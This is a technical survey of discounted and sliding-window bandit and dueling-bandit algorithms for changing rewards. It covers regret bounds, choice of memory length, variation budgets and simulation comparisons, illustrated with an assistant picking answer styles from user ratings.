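# Discounted and sliding-window algorithms for non-stationary bandits and dueling bandits

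## Bandit problems, regret and memory length

A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem in which a learner chooses one of K options in every round and sees the reward of that option only. The options are called arms, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out at different rates. Statisticians have studied the problem since William Thompson's 1933 work on drug testing, and websites now use bandit algorithms to choose headlines, adverts and search results. In the classical version, each arm has a fixed average reward. In a non-stationary bandit, the averages change, so old observations lose their value and the learner needs a rule for forgetting them. A dueling bandit replaces numerical rewards with comparisons. The learner picks two arms and finds out only which one a user preferred. In both variants, the hard design choice is how much past data to keep when the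 rate of change is unknown.

### Learning when rewards stay fixed

Suppose an assistant can answer a recurring question with a short answer, a worked example or an analogy. These are the learner's three arms. After each answer the user gives a thumbs-up (reward 1) or a thumbs-down (reward 0). Users approve of the short answer 70% of the time, the worked example 60% and the analogy 40%, but the learner doesn't know these rates at the start. The horizon, T, is the number of rounds. The gap of an arm is the best mean reward minus the arm's own, so the worked example has a gap of 0.1 and the analogy a gap of 0.3.

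A learner that always plays the arm that looks best can get stuck on a worse arm. If it tries each style once and only the worked example earns a thumbs-up, the other two have an average of 0. The worked example's average never falls back to 0, so the learner never tries the short answer again. It has to explore (play arms to learn about them) as well as exploit (play the arm that looks best), and every round of exploration may lose reward. Regret is the total expected reward of always playing the best arm, minus the total expected reward of the arms the learner played. It equals the sum, over all arms, of the gap times the number of plays.

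The simplest remedy is to try every arm equally often and then commit to the apparent winner. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, shows that the regret of this plan grows like T^(2/3), because it spends as many rounds on hopeless arms as on promising ones. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, does better by letting the observed rewards steer the exploration. In each round it plays the arm with the highest index:

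index of arm a = average reward of a + √(2 log T / n(a))

where n(a) is the number of times the learner has played a. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks as the plays add up. Take a horizon of one million rounds. After 60 short answers, 30 worked examples and 10 analogies, with averages equal to the true rates, the indices are about 1.38, 1.56 and 2.06. The learner plays the analogy, the worst arm, because it has hardly tried it. With a hundred times as many plays of each, the indices are about 0.77, 0.70 and 0.57, and the short answer wins.

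The regret grows only like log T because the bonuses limit how often UCB plays a suboptimal arm. With high probability, every average lies within its bonus of the true mean. When that holds, the index of the best arm is at least the best mean, and the index of any other arm is at most its mean plus twice its bonus. UCB can therefore play an arm with gap Δ only while twice its bonus is at least Δ, which happens at most about 8 log T / Δ² times. Each play adds Δ to the regret, so the arm contributes at most about 8 log T / Δ. Over a million rounds, this bound is roughly 1,100 for the worked-example arm and 370 for the analogy arm, and squaring the horizon would only double these figures.

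The formula grows without bound as the gap goes to zero, so the worst case needs another argument. Slivkins splits the arms at some threshold ε. Arms with gaps below ε add at most εT to the regret in total, however often the learner plays them. Each remaining arm adds at most on the order of log T / ε. Setting ε to √(K log T / T) balances the two parts and gives a gap-free bound, meaning one that holds whatever the gaps, on the order of √(KT log T). The hardest problems have gaps of about √(K/T), which are too small to detect reliably within the horizon but large enough to produce total regret of about √(KT).

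No algorithm can improve on √(KT) in the worst case by more than a constant factor, so √(KT) is the minimax rate, the growth of the worst-case regret under the best possible algorithm. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, prove both the logarithmic bound and the worst-case bound for the same UCB rule, and note that refined algorithms remove the remaining logarithm. Most papers omit the logarithm and write Õ(√(KT)), where the O hides constant factors and the tilde hides logarithmic ones. At a million rounds √(log T) is about 3.7, so the hidden factors matter in practice even though they do not change the rate.

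### Static and dynamic regret

When the rewards change, the arm that is best over the whole horizon may not be best in every round. Static regret compares the learner with that single arm, while dynamic regret compares it with an oracle that plays the best arm in each round.

Static and dynamic regret can differ even when there are only two arms and their mean rewards swap once. Over 1,000 rounds, let arm A have a mean reward of 0.8 for the first 500 rounds and 0.2 afterwards, and let arm B have 0.2 and then 0.8. Playing either arm throughout earns 500 in expectation, so a learner that always plays A has zero static regret, although A is the worse arm half the time. An oracle that always plays the better arm earns 800, so the learner's dynamic regret is 300. If the horizon T grows and the swap stays at the midpoint, static regret stays at zero and dynamic regret grows as 0.3T. In *Optimal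 Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) give this as a limitation of guarantees against a fixed arm, since the gap between the two benchmarks can grow linearly with T.

Low static regret is still useful, and a learner can aim for it alongside low dynamic regret. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (2026) considers a case with two arms and losses instead of rewards. Arm 1 always has a loss of ½. Arm 2 usually has a loss of 1, but in every stretch of √T rounds its loss may be 0 for up to half of the time. Arm 1 is the best single choice, but a learner that always plays it misses every round in which arm 2 has zero loss. The proposed learner plays only arm 1 in some stretches. In the others, it tries arm 2 with probability T^(−1/4) per round and, if the loss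 is 0, stays until the loss returns to 1. It achieves static regret of order √T and dynamic regret of order T^(3/4).

Dynamic regret has critics too, because its oracle knows mean rewards that no learner could know. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) constructs a family of bandits that come arbitrarily close to stationary, yet in which even an optimal learner has dynamic regret near 0.1T. Large dynamic regret can therefore reflect an unreachable benchmark rather than a poor algorithm. Most of the theory of forgetting still uses dynamic regret, so from here on "regret" alone means dynamic regret.

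### Three ways to forget, on one scale

An ordinary average reacts slowly to a swap. If the learner has played arm A for all of the first 500 rounds and plays it for 100 more, its average is still 0.7, well above the arm's current mean reward of 0.2. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) study a sliding window and a discount factor as remedies. Both keep the UCB rule and change only the data it uses.

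A sliding window weights the last τ rounds equally and ignores everything older. Discounting keeps every observation but multiplies its weight by a factor γ below 1 each round, so an observation k rounds old has weight γ^k. The weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 1/(1−γ), so a discount factor of 0.99 is comparable to a window of 100 rounds. The bluntest method is to restart, discarding all data at set times.

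Memory length, the number of recent rounds that effectively count, puts all of them on one scale. It is τ for a window, about 1/(1−γ) for discounting and the length of a block for restarts. Equal memory lengths still treat individual ratings differently:

| Method | Setting for a memory of 100 rounds | Weight of a rating 50 rounds old | Weight of a rating 150 rounds old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | τ = 100 | 1 | 0 |
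| Discounting | γ = 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Restarts | every 100 rounds | 1, or 0 if a restart came in between | 0 |

The scale is measured in rounds, which are divided among the arms. With a memory of 100 rounds, each of the three answer styles has about 33 ratings if all are played equally often. The difference between the average ratings of the short answer and the worked example then has a standard error of about 0.12, which is larger than the true gap of 0.1.

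A longer memory makes the averages less noisy because each uses more ratings, but ratings from before a change can then bias the averages towards outdated values.

The same trade-off appears in *Trading-Off Static and Dynamic Regret in Online Least-Squares and Beyond* (2019), which concerns a prediction problem without arms. Setting γ = 1 − T^(−β) gives a memory of T^β rounds. The bound on static regret is then of order T^(1−β), which falls as the memory grows. The bound on dynamic regret is of order T^β(1 + V), where V is the total movement of the target, and it rises as the memory grows. Neither a very short nor a very long memory is safe without some idea of how much the target moves, so the theory requires a measure of change.

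### Counting changes and adding them up

Two measures dominate the literature. The number of changes, S, counts how many times the reward distributions change. Garivier and Moulines write it as Υ and call the moments of change breakpoints. The variation budget, V, comes from Besbes and colleagues. It is an upper limit on the total movement of the mean rewards, where each round contributes the largest change in any arm's mean:

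Σ over t of max over a of |μ(a, t+1) − μ(a, t)| ≤ V

Here μ(a, t) is the mean reward of arm a in round t.

In the swap example, S is 1 and the total movement V is 0.6. Suppose instead that users slowly tire of the analogy, so that its approval rate falls by 0.00001 per round over 10,000 rounds. The means change in every round, so S is 9,999, but V is only about 0.1. This environment is nearly stationary as measured by V, yet close to the worst possible as measured by S. The reverse mismatch cannot be as large, because with rewards between 0 and 1 each change adds at most 1 to V, so V never exceeds S.

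V does not specify when the rewards change. Besbes and colleagues illustrate this with two reward patterns that both use up a budget of 3, one over the whole horizon and the other in the first third. Neither measure shows whether a change matters to the learner. In the drift just described, the analogy starts as the worst arm and only gets worse. The short answer stays best throughout, so a learner that had settled on it would lose nothing by ignoring all 9,999 changes.

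### When the feedback is a preference

Numerical ratings are often unavailable or hard to interpret, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys bandit algorithms that learn from such comparisons. In each round the learner picks arms i and j, and arm i wins with probability P(i, j). For K arms, these probabilities form a K × K preference matrix. Since one of the two must win, P(i, j) + P(j, i) = 1, and every entry on the diagonal is ½.

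A Condorcet winner is an arm that beats every other arm with probability above ½. If the matrix has one, the usual regret of a duel is the average of the Condorcet winner's probabilities of beating the two chosen arms, minus ½. The regret is zero when the learner duels the Condorcet winner with itself. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (2026) explicitly allows this duel, which yields no information.

A Condorcet winner need not exist. If users prefer short answers to worked examples, worked examples to analogies and analogies to short answers, each with probability 0.6, then every style loses to some other. Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, found no Condorcet winner in a matrix they built from Microsoft web-search data. They favour the Borda score, an arm's average probability of beating the other arms, because some arm always has the highest score. They also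 give a case in which the two criteria disagree. With three answer styles it looks like this, each row showing how often that style wins:

| | vs short answer | vs worked example | vs analogy | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Worked example | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.745 |
| Analogy | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.245 |

The short answer is the Condorcet winner, but only narrowly. The worked example has a much higher Borda score, and Jamieson and colleagues argue that it should win in such a case.

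The Borda score is also practical to estimate. An arm's score is its probability of beating a randomly chosen opponent, so the learner can treat the outcome of such a duel as an ordinary reward and run an ordinary bandit algorithm. However, it must keep dueling against poor arms to measure the good ones. For preferences that stay fixed, *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) gives minimax rates of √(KT) for Condorcet regret and K^(1/3)T^(2/3) for Borda regret. Ignoring the factors of K, these rates are 1,000 and 10,000 respectively at a million rounds.

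Many papers avoid the choice between winners by assuming that a hidden reward lies behind the preferences. The Bradley–Terry model, which *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) adopts as a standard choice, gives each arm a reward r and sets

P(i, j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j))))

Equal rewards give ½, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73 and a lead of 2 about 0.88. Only differences matter, so adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the preferences. The model puts the arms in a single order, so there are no cycles and the arm with the highest reward wins under both criteria. The model cannot reproduce the table above. The worked example and the analogy do equally well against the short answer there, so they would need equal rewards, but one beats the other every time.

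When preferences drift, each round has its own preference matrix, and regret compares the learner with that round's winner. S counts the rounds in which the matrix changes, although some papers count only changes of winner. V bounds the sum over rounds of the largest change in any entry. Suppose the short answer's chance of beating the worked example falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and the probabilities for all other pairs stay the same. S is 1 and the sum bounded by V is 0.02, but the worked example becomes the Condorcet winner, while the Borda winner does not change. A learner that keeps dueling the short answer with itself then has a Condorcet regret of 0.01 per round.

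## Discounted and sliding-window UCB for abrupt changes, 2002–2011

*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) makes no assumptions about how rewards arise and lets an adversary choose any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1 for each arm. It compares the learner with any sequence of arms and defines the sequence's hardness, h, as one plus the number of times it switches arm. If the rewards change S times, the oracle's sequence has a hardness of at most S + 1, so a bound in terms of h also bounds dynamic regret.

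Their algorithm, EXP3.S, keeps a weight w(a) for each arm, with W for the total. In each round it plays arm a with probability

p(a) = (1 − η) w(a)/W + η/K

where η is an exploration rate. The learner then divides the reward it received by the probability of the arm it played. If it plays an arm in one round out of ten, it multiplies that arm's rewards by ten, which makes the estimates correct on average. Every other arm gets an estimate of 0 for the round. With x̂(a) for the estimate, each weight changes to

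w(a) exp(η x̂(a)/K) + (eα/K) W

where α is a small positive number and e is about 2.718. The second term makes tracking possible. Without it, an arm with a long bad record would have a vanishingly small weight and might need just as long to recover. The term gives every arm a small share of the total weight in each round, so a newly good arm has to make up a factor of at most about K/α. This costs about (K/η) log(K/α) in regret, once for each stretch between switches. The full bound is

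regret ≤ K (h log(K/α) + eαT)/η + (e − 1) ηT

With α = 1/T, the first part falls as η grows and the second part rises, so the best η depends on h. Choosing η with knowledge of h can achieve regret of order √(hKT log(KT)). If η is set without using h, the bound is of order h√(KT log(KT)), which is larger by a factor of √h, or ten for 99 changes, ignoring constants.

EXP3.S has no explicit memory length. The drawback of its generality is that it plays random arms at rate η for as long as it runs, whereas UCB explores less and less when rewards come from fixed distributions. This was a reason to keep UCB and change only how it averages past rewards.

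Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Discounted UCB*, made that change in 2006, for a competition on exploration and exploitation. They started from a version of UCB whose bonus depends on the estimated variance of the rewards, and multiplied every past reward and every past play by γ once per round. If m is an arm's discounted average, N its discounted number of plays and n the sum of these numbers over all arms, the index is

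m + √(max(m(1 − m), 0.002) · log n / N)

A reward of 0 or 1 with mean m has variance m(1 − m), so an arm with a response rate of 1% gets a bonus about one fifth as large as that of an arm with a rate of 50% and the same number of plays. In runs of up to 100,000 rounds, Kocsis and Szepesvári tried discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999 on one task, and 0.9999, 0.99999 and 1 on two others, which correspond to memories ranging from 100 rounds to the entire past. They had no regret bound. Their closing slide lists as open problems a bound that depends on how fast response rates vary and an algorithm that adapts to that speed by itself.

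### The two algorithms

Garivier and Moulines solved the first of these problems for abrupt changes in their 2008 manuscript, revised and published in 2011 as *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Switching Bandit Problems*. They assume independent rewards between 0 and B. The reward distributions stay constant except at S unknown moments, which do not depend on the learner's actions.

Discounted UCB, or D-UCB, starts by playing each arm once. After t rounds it computes three quantities for each arm a, where the sums run over the past rounds s in which it played a, and X(s) is the reward it received:

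count: N(a) = Σ γ^(t−s)

mean: m(a) = Σ γ^(t−s) X(s) / N(a)

bonus: c(a) = 2B √(ξ log n / N(a))

Here n is again the sum of the counts over all arms, and the constant ξ controls how much the learner explores. The learner plays the arm with the largest m(a) + c(a). With γ = 1, this is ordinary UCB.

Sliding-window UCB, or SW-UCB, uses the same rule with sums that cover only the last τ rounds:

count: N(a) = number of plays of a in the last τ rounds

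mean: m(a) = sum of the rewards from those plays / N(a)

bonus: c(a) = B √(ξ log(min(t, τ)) / N(a))

Both algorithms return to neglected arms without testing for a change, because an arm's count falls while the learner plays others. Under discounting, the sum of rewards and the count shrink by the same factor, so an unplayed arm's estimated mean stays the same and only its bonus grows. At γ = 0.99, the bonus is about 65% larger after 100 rounds without a play. With a sliding window, an unplayed arm's past plays drop out one at a time, oldest first, so both its estimated mean and its bonus can change. Once the last play has dropped out, the bonus is infinite and the learner must play the arm again.

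The two bonuses differ by a factor of 2, apart from the logarithms. The regret proofs explain why.

### Where the regret comes from

Both proofs count the rounds in which the learner plays arm a when another arm is better. Each of these rounds adds at most B to the regret. Let Δ be the smallest positive gap that arm a has at any time.

For τ rounds after a change, the sliding window still contains rewards from before the change, which may point to the wrong arm. Garivier and Moulines count all of these rounds as lost, whatever the learner does in them, which adds at most τS to the total over S changes.

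In every other round, the window contains only current data, and the argument resembles the one for ordinary UCB. If arm a has at least 4B²ξ log τ / Δ² plays in the window, twice its bonus is at most Δ. The learner then plays it only if an average is off by more than its bonus. If arm a has fewer plays than this, the learner may still be unsure about it. To count such plays, cut the horizon into blocks of τ rounds. At the last uncertain play in a block, the window still includes every earlier play from the same block, so a block cannot contain more uncertain plays than the threshold allows. There are about T/τ blocks, and the learner may have to relearn the arm in each of them. The cost is about

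(T/τ) · 4B²ξ log τ / Δ²

A learner with a window keeps discarding the evidence that an arm is bad, so it repeatedly incurs regret to relearn this, even if nothing ever changes, whereas ordinary UCB incurs that regret only once.

There remain the rounds in which an average is off by more than its bonus. The usual inequality for such errors, Hoeffding's, assumes a fixed number of observations, but here the number of plays in the window depends on earlier rewards. Garivier and Moulines therefore prove a version for averages with a random number of terms. It adds a logarithmic factor to the probability of an error, which becomes about log τ / τ per round when ξ is above ½. Over T rounds, this adds another term of order T log τ / τ. Altogether, the expected number of bad plays of arm a is at most

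C · T log τ / τ + τS + log² τ

As the window and the number of blocks grow, C approaches 4B²ξ/Δ² plus a constant that depends only on ξ. The last term covers the rounds before the window is full.

Discounting complicates the period after a change because old rewards never disappear entirely. In a 2011 talk, Garivier and Moulines write the discounted average as the sum of the current mean, a bias from outdated rewards, and random noise. If the mean of an arm with a long history falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the learner keeps playing that arm with γ = 0.99, the expected discounted average is still 0.42 after 100 rounds and 0.23 after 300. With a sliding window of 100 rounds, the expected average is exactly 0.2 after 100 rounds.

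The bias lasts longer for an arm that the learner rarely plays. If the arm's count is 10 at the time of the change, old rewards still have a total weight of 3.7 after 100 rounds, so one new reward then makes up only about a fifth of the average.

The proof has to cover both kinds of arm. After D rounds, all the outdated rewards together weigh at most γ^D/(1 − γ), so the bias of an arm with count N is at most

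B · min(1, γ^D / ((1 − γ)N))

Since min(1, x) never exceeds √x, the bias is also at most B√(γ^D / ((1 − γ)N)). This bound shrinks with N at the same rate as the bonus, so for a large enough D it is at most half the bonus for every arm, however often the learner has played it. The other half covers the noise. D-UCB's bonus therefore has an extra factor of 2, which SW-UCB doesn't need because its window removes this bias.

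The waiting time D is about m log m, where m = 1/(1 − γ) is the memory length. The bound on the number of bad plays becomes

C′ · T log m / m + S m log m

where C′ approaches 16eB²ξ/Δ² plus a constant as γ approaches 1. Compared with the bound for a window of the same length, each change costs an extra factor of log m. The main constant in the relearning term is also about 11 times as large. These are differences between upper bounds, and the two algorithms need not differ as much in practice.

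### Choosing the memory length

A longer memory makes relearning rarer and each change more expensive. For the window, Garivier and Moulines recommend

τ = 2B √(T log T / S)

This is the value at which 4B² T log T / τ equals τS. To get from the bound to the formula, replace log τ by log T and ξ/Δ² by 1, and ignore the smaller terms. The same steps give the discount factor. Both terms of that bound contain log m, so the logarithms cancel, and setting 16B² T/m equal to Sm gives m = 4B√(T/S), or

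γ = 1 − √(S/T) / (4B)

For fixed gaps, the regret is then of order √(ST log T) with the sliding window and √(ST) log T with discounting. With either method, quadrupling the number of changes halves the appropriate memory length and doubles the regret.

Replacing ξ/Δ² by 1 lets the learner set the window without knowing the gaps, but it makes the window depend on the units of reward. If an advertiser records revenue in cents instead of dollars, B becomes 100 times as large and so does the recommended window, although the problem is the same. The units cancel in the bound itself, because B appears there only in the ratio B/Δ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the formulas amount to assuming large gaps. Smaller gaps call for a longer memory, because the learner needs more plays to tell the arms apart.

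The bounds also become useless as the gaps shrink, because they contain a factor of 1/Δ². *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that no choice of window can keep SW-UCB's regret near √T when gaps may be arbitrarily small.

The learner also has to know S, the number of changes. If it assumes S₀ changes instead, its bound is proportional to √S₀ + S/√S₀, ignoring logarithms, compared with 2√S when S₀ = S. Overestimating or underestimating S by a factor of 100 makes the bound about five times as large. If the learner always assumes a single change, its bound grows like S√T, as the bound for EXP3.S does when S is unknown.

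Knowing T is less important. If S grows like T^β for a known β below 1, the learner can divide time into periods that double in length and choose a new γ or τ for each. The regret is then of order T^((1+β)/2), up to logarithms. Garivier and Moulines had no similar solution for an unknown β. They wrote that designing an algorithm that detects changes without knowing their typical spacing "is not an easy task", and suggested setting the parameters from the data.

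As β approaches 1, the exponent (1+β)/2 approaches 1 too. At β = 1 changes arrive at a constant rate r, so that S = rT. The bound for the window becomes

T · (C log τ / τ + rτ)

and the bracket does not shrink as T grows. The best window now depends only on r. It is about 2B√(log(1/r)/r), and the regret is of order T√(r log(1/r)). If the users of the assistant in the running example change their tastes once every 1,000 rounds on average, the recommended window is about 166 rounds and √(r log(1/r)) is about 0.08. Running the assistant for twice as long doubles the regret. The reason is that the learner meets a new problem every 1,000 rounds, and its experience with earlier ones does not make the next one any cheaper to learn. Slower change does help. With one change every 100,000 rounds, the figure of 0.08 falls to about 0.01.

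### Why logarithmic regret is out of reach

Ordinary UCB has regret of order log T when nothing changes. Garivier and Moulines prove that no algorithm, with or without explicit forgetting, can keep this rate and also cope with a few changes.

Suppose rewards are fixed and an algorithm plays some inferior arm n times, on average, over a horizon of T rounds. If the horizon is divided into epochs of equal length and this arm becomes the best during one epoch chosen at random, the rewards change twice. The algorithm can discover the improvement only by playing the arm within that epoch, and until it does, it behaves exactly as if nothing had changed. If the epochs are short enough to contain only about one such play on average, the algorithm often gets too little evidence to react. These epochs have length of order T/n, and the regret is of the same order. Frequent exploration makes the algorithm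 less likely to miss an improvement but loses reward when there is none to find.

In the earlier example of three answer styles, with a million rounds and approval rates of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, a change could raise the analogy's approval rate to 0.9 for one epoch. A learner that plays the analogy 100 times when nothing changes loses 30 thumbs-up on it. For this learner, the argument uses an epoch of about 11,800 rounds, and the learner misses the best arm in at least a third of them on average. It loses at least 0.2 thumbs-up in each missed round, for a total of nearly 800. A learner that plays the analogy 1,000 times loses 300 when nothing changes, but its loss from a missed change falls to about 80. The product of the two losses is about 24,000 in both cases.

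By the theorem, the regret with the hidden change is also at least CT divided by the regret without it, for a constant C that depends on the reward distributions. UCB's regret without changes is of order log T, so its regret with a hidden change is at least of order T/log T, which is close to linear. For every algorithm, the product of the two regrets is at least CT, so the regret is at least √(CT), which is of order √T, in at least one of the two environments.

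The classical minimax bound also grows as √T, but its hard cases have gaps that shrink as the horizon grows. Garivier and Moulines keep the gaps fixed in their construction, which shows that two changes are enough to raise the best achievable rate from log T to √T even when the arms are easy to tell apart.

For a fixed number of changes and fixed gaps, the upper bounds of both algorithms match this lower bound up to logarithmic factors. However, the construction uses only two changes, so it does not show that regret must grow with √S.

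### Two simulations

Garivier and Moulines compare their algorithms with EXP3.S and ordinary UCB in two environments where all rewards are 0 or 1. The first has three arms and 10,000 rounds. Arm 1 has a mean reward of 0.5 and arm 2 has a mean of 0.3 throughout. Arm 3 has a mean of 0.4, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it rises to 0.9. A learner that plays arm 1 in every round has a regret of 800, all from those 2,000 rounds.

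With S = 2 and B = 1, the recommended settings are easy to compute. They differ from the ones in the simulation:

| Algorithm | Recommended setting | Setting in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| SW-UCB | τ ≈ 429 | τ = 4√(T log T) ≈ 1,214 |
| D-UCB | γ ≈ 0.9965 (memory of about 283 rounds) | γ = 1 − 1/(4√T) = 0.9975 (memory of 400 rounds) |

The simulation uses the discount factor recommended for a single change. The window is 2.8 times the length given by the formula, although the paper refers to its own tuning rules for the choice. A longer window is defensible because the formula ignores the gaps, two of which are only 0.1 and 0.2. But the window is also three times as long as the memory of D-UCB, so the simulation compares two memory lengths as well as two ways of forgetting.

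Ordinary UCB does best at first and reacts quickly when arm 3 improves. It has played arm 3 less often than arm 1, so arm 3 still has a sizeable bonus, and a few good rewards are enough to attract more plays. After round 5,000, it takes a very long time to return to arm 1. Suppose, roughly, that it has played arm 3 about 1,900 times at a mean of 0.9, ignoring everything earlier. After another 4,400 plays at a mean of 0.4, the average of arm 3 is still about 0.55, above the 0.5 of arm 1, and most of the remaining rounds are over.

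Both forgetting algorithms recover much faster than ordinary UCB and EXP3.S, and SW-UCB does slightly better than D-UCB. EXP3.S has the advantage of being given S, but its setting makes it play a random arm in about 6% of rounds.

The theorems do not explain these results because they guarantee nothing at this horizon. With the simulation's window of 1,214 rounds and ξ = 0.6, the bound allows more than 14,000 bad plays of arm 3 in only 10,000 rounds. The proof requires about 1,700 plays of the arm within the window to resolve a gap of 0.1, but the window holds only 1,214 rounds. For D-UCB, the waiting time after each change is about 2,560 rounds, longer than the whole middle stretch. The algorithms perform well because the improvement of arm 3 creates a gap of 0.4, which a learner can detect quickly, and confusing arm 1 with arm 3 at other times adds only 0.1 to the regret per round.

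In the second environment, arm 2 always has a mean of 0.5, while the mean of arm 1 follows a cosine wave between 0.1 and 0.9. The best arm changes periodically, and the two means are almost equal around each change. D-UCB and SW-UCB perform about equally well, and both have lower regret than ordinary UCB and EXP3.S. The theorems for abrupt changes give no useful regret bound here because the means change in almost every round. The simulation suggests that the algorithms can still follow slow drift, at least when the arms are nearly equal around each change of the best arm.

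Garivier and Moulines's two test environments have few arms and large swings, so they are weak evidence for a general ranking of the algorithms, although the paper calls them "modest and yet representative". Garivier and Moulines expect EXP3.S to be more robust when rewards are not independent random draws.

### Thompson sampling with a limited memory

The same two ways of forgetting also work with Thompson sampling, which William Thompson introduced in 1933. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean reward. In every round, it draws one value from each distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. An uncertain arm has a wide distribution and sometimes produces a high draw, so the method explores without a separate bonus.

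When rewards are 0 or 1, the learner can model each arm's mean reward with a Beta distribution determined by the arm's counts of successes and failures. In every round, *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (Raj and Kalyani, 2017) multiplies both counts for every arm by γ before adding the latest result. As in D-UCB, the mean of an unplayed arm barely changes while its uncertainty grows. For example, after 30 successes and 20 failures, the distribution has a mean of about 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the arm then goes unplayed for 100 rounds at γ = 0.99, the standard deviation rises to about 0.11.

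Discounting all arms matters because an older method, Dynamic Thompson Sampling, discounts only the arm just played. Raj and Kalyani point out that this fails when the preferred arm stays exactly as good as before and a neglected arm becomes better. The preferred arm's rewards give no reason to try another arm, and the learner's uncertainty about the neglected arm never grows. Raj and Kalyani derive the exact probability of choosing the worse of two arms from the current distributions, but they do not prove a regret bound.

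*Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Qi, Wang and Zhu, 2023) proves a regret bound for a version of the algorithm that uses normal distributions. Each draw has the discounted average as its mean and 1/N as its variance, up to a cap, where N is the discounted count. With γ = 1 − √(S/T), the regret is of order √(ST) log² T for fixed gaps, which matches the D-UCB bound except for an extra logarithmic factor. The constant in the bound includes e²⁵, about 72 billion, so the bound describes how regret grows but can't be used to estimate its size at realistic horizons.

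*Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings* (Trovò, Paladino and colleagues, 2020) gives regret bounds for abrupt changes, smooth changes and a mixture of both. If S grows like T^β, the bound for abrupt changes is of order T^((1+β)/2) up to logarithms, the same as for SW-UCB. In a later paper with the same title, Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024) correct and extend this analysis, covering one version based on Beta distributions and another based on normal distributions.

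The recommended memory is again proportional to √(T/S), but the constant factor varies. With two changes in 10,000 rounds, Qi and colleagues' formula gives a memory of about 71 rounds, a quarter of the 283 recommended for D-UCB.

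## Variation budgets and gradual drift, 2014–2023

A memory proportional to √(T/S) makes little sense when rewards drift slightly in every round. In the earlier example of users slowly tiring of the analogy, the number of changes S is 9,999 over 10,000 rounds, so the SW-UCB formula gives a window of six rounds, or two ratings per answer style. The regret bound, of order √(ST log T), is about 30,000, three times the number of rounds. But the variation budget V is only about 0.1, so an average over thousands of rounds would still be roughly right.

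Besbes and colleagues point out that algorithms tuned for a finite number of changes can have linear regret when that number grows with the horizon T. Their variation budget V does not limit the number of changes. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi introduced it in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013), where the learner picks a point from a continuous range to minimise a changing function. In both this setting and the bandit setting, the average regret per round can shrink to zero only if V grows more slowly than T.

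### The best window for one drifting mean

The effect of drift on memory length is easiest to see with a single arm. Suppose its mean reward moves by δ per round, always in the same direction, and individual rewards have standard deviation σ. The learner estimates the current mean by averaging the last τ rewards. These are about τ/2 rounds old on average, so the estimate lags behind by about δτ/2. Its variance is σ²/τ. The expected squared error is the squared lag plus the variance:

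δ²τ²/4 + σ²/τ

The first term grows with the window and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives δ²τ/2 = σ²/τ², so the best window is

τ = (2σ²/δ²)^(1/3)

If the drift spreads a budget V evenly over the horizon, δ is V/T and the best window is proportional to (T/V)^(2/3). With T = 10,000 and σ = 0.5, the largest possible value for rewards of 0 or 1, the formula gives:

| Budget V | Drift per round | Best window | Lag | Standard deviation of the average | Typical error |
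|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 368 rounds | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.032 |
| 8 | 0.0008 | 92 rounds | 0.037 | 0.052 | 0.064 |

When drift is eight times as large, the best window is a quarter as long and the error doubles. Moderate mistakes in window length add little error. A window half the best length raises the typical error by 19%, and one twice the best length raises it by 29%. Large mistakes do more harm when the window is too long. A window ten times too short multiplies the error by 2.6, and one ten times too long multiplies it by 5.8.

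The scaling holds even if the drift is unsteady. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) assumes only that the mean moves by at most δ between periods, and derives an optimal window of order δ^(−2/3) and an error of order δ^(1/3), the best possible order. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) likewise splits the error in more general learning problems into a statistical error of about 1/√r for the most recent r samples and an error from drift.

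If a learner with K arms plays them all equally often, each average has variance Kσ²/τ, and the best window grows by a factor of K^(1/3). For three answer styles and V = 1, the best window is 531 rounds instead of 368. An error of order δ^(1/3) in every round would add up to Tδ^(1/3) = V^(1/3)T^(2/3). This rate turns out to be right for bandits, but the derivation is only a heuristic because a good learner does not play all arms equally and an estimation error adds regret only when it puts the wrong arm first.

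### Why no learner can beat the rate

Besbes and colleagues prove that every learner has regret of at least order (KV)^(1/3)T^(2/3) on some sequence of rewards within the budget. They cut the horizon into blocks of b rounds. In each block, one arm has a mean reward of ½ + ε and all the others have ½. They draw the better arm independently at random for each block, so nothing the learner discovers in one block helps it in the next.

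Two conditions limit ε. At each of the roughly T/b boundaries the means move by at most ε, so the sequence stays within the budget if ε is at most Vb/T. The better arm must also be hard to find. Recognising an advantage of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² plays of each arm, or K/ε² rounds altogether, so the learner often fails within a block if ε is about √(K/b). The two conditions meet at

b = K^(1/3)(T/V)^(2/3) and ε = (KV/T)^(1/3)

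The learner then fails to choose the better arm in a constant fraction of rounds and loses ε each time, so its regret is of order εT = (KV)^(1/3)T^(2/3).

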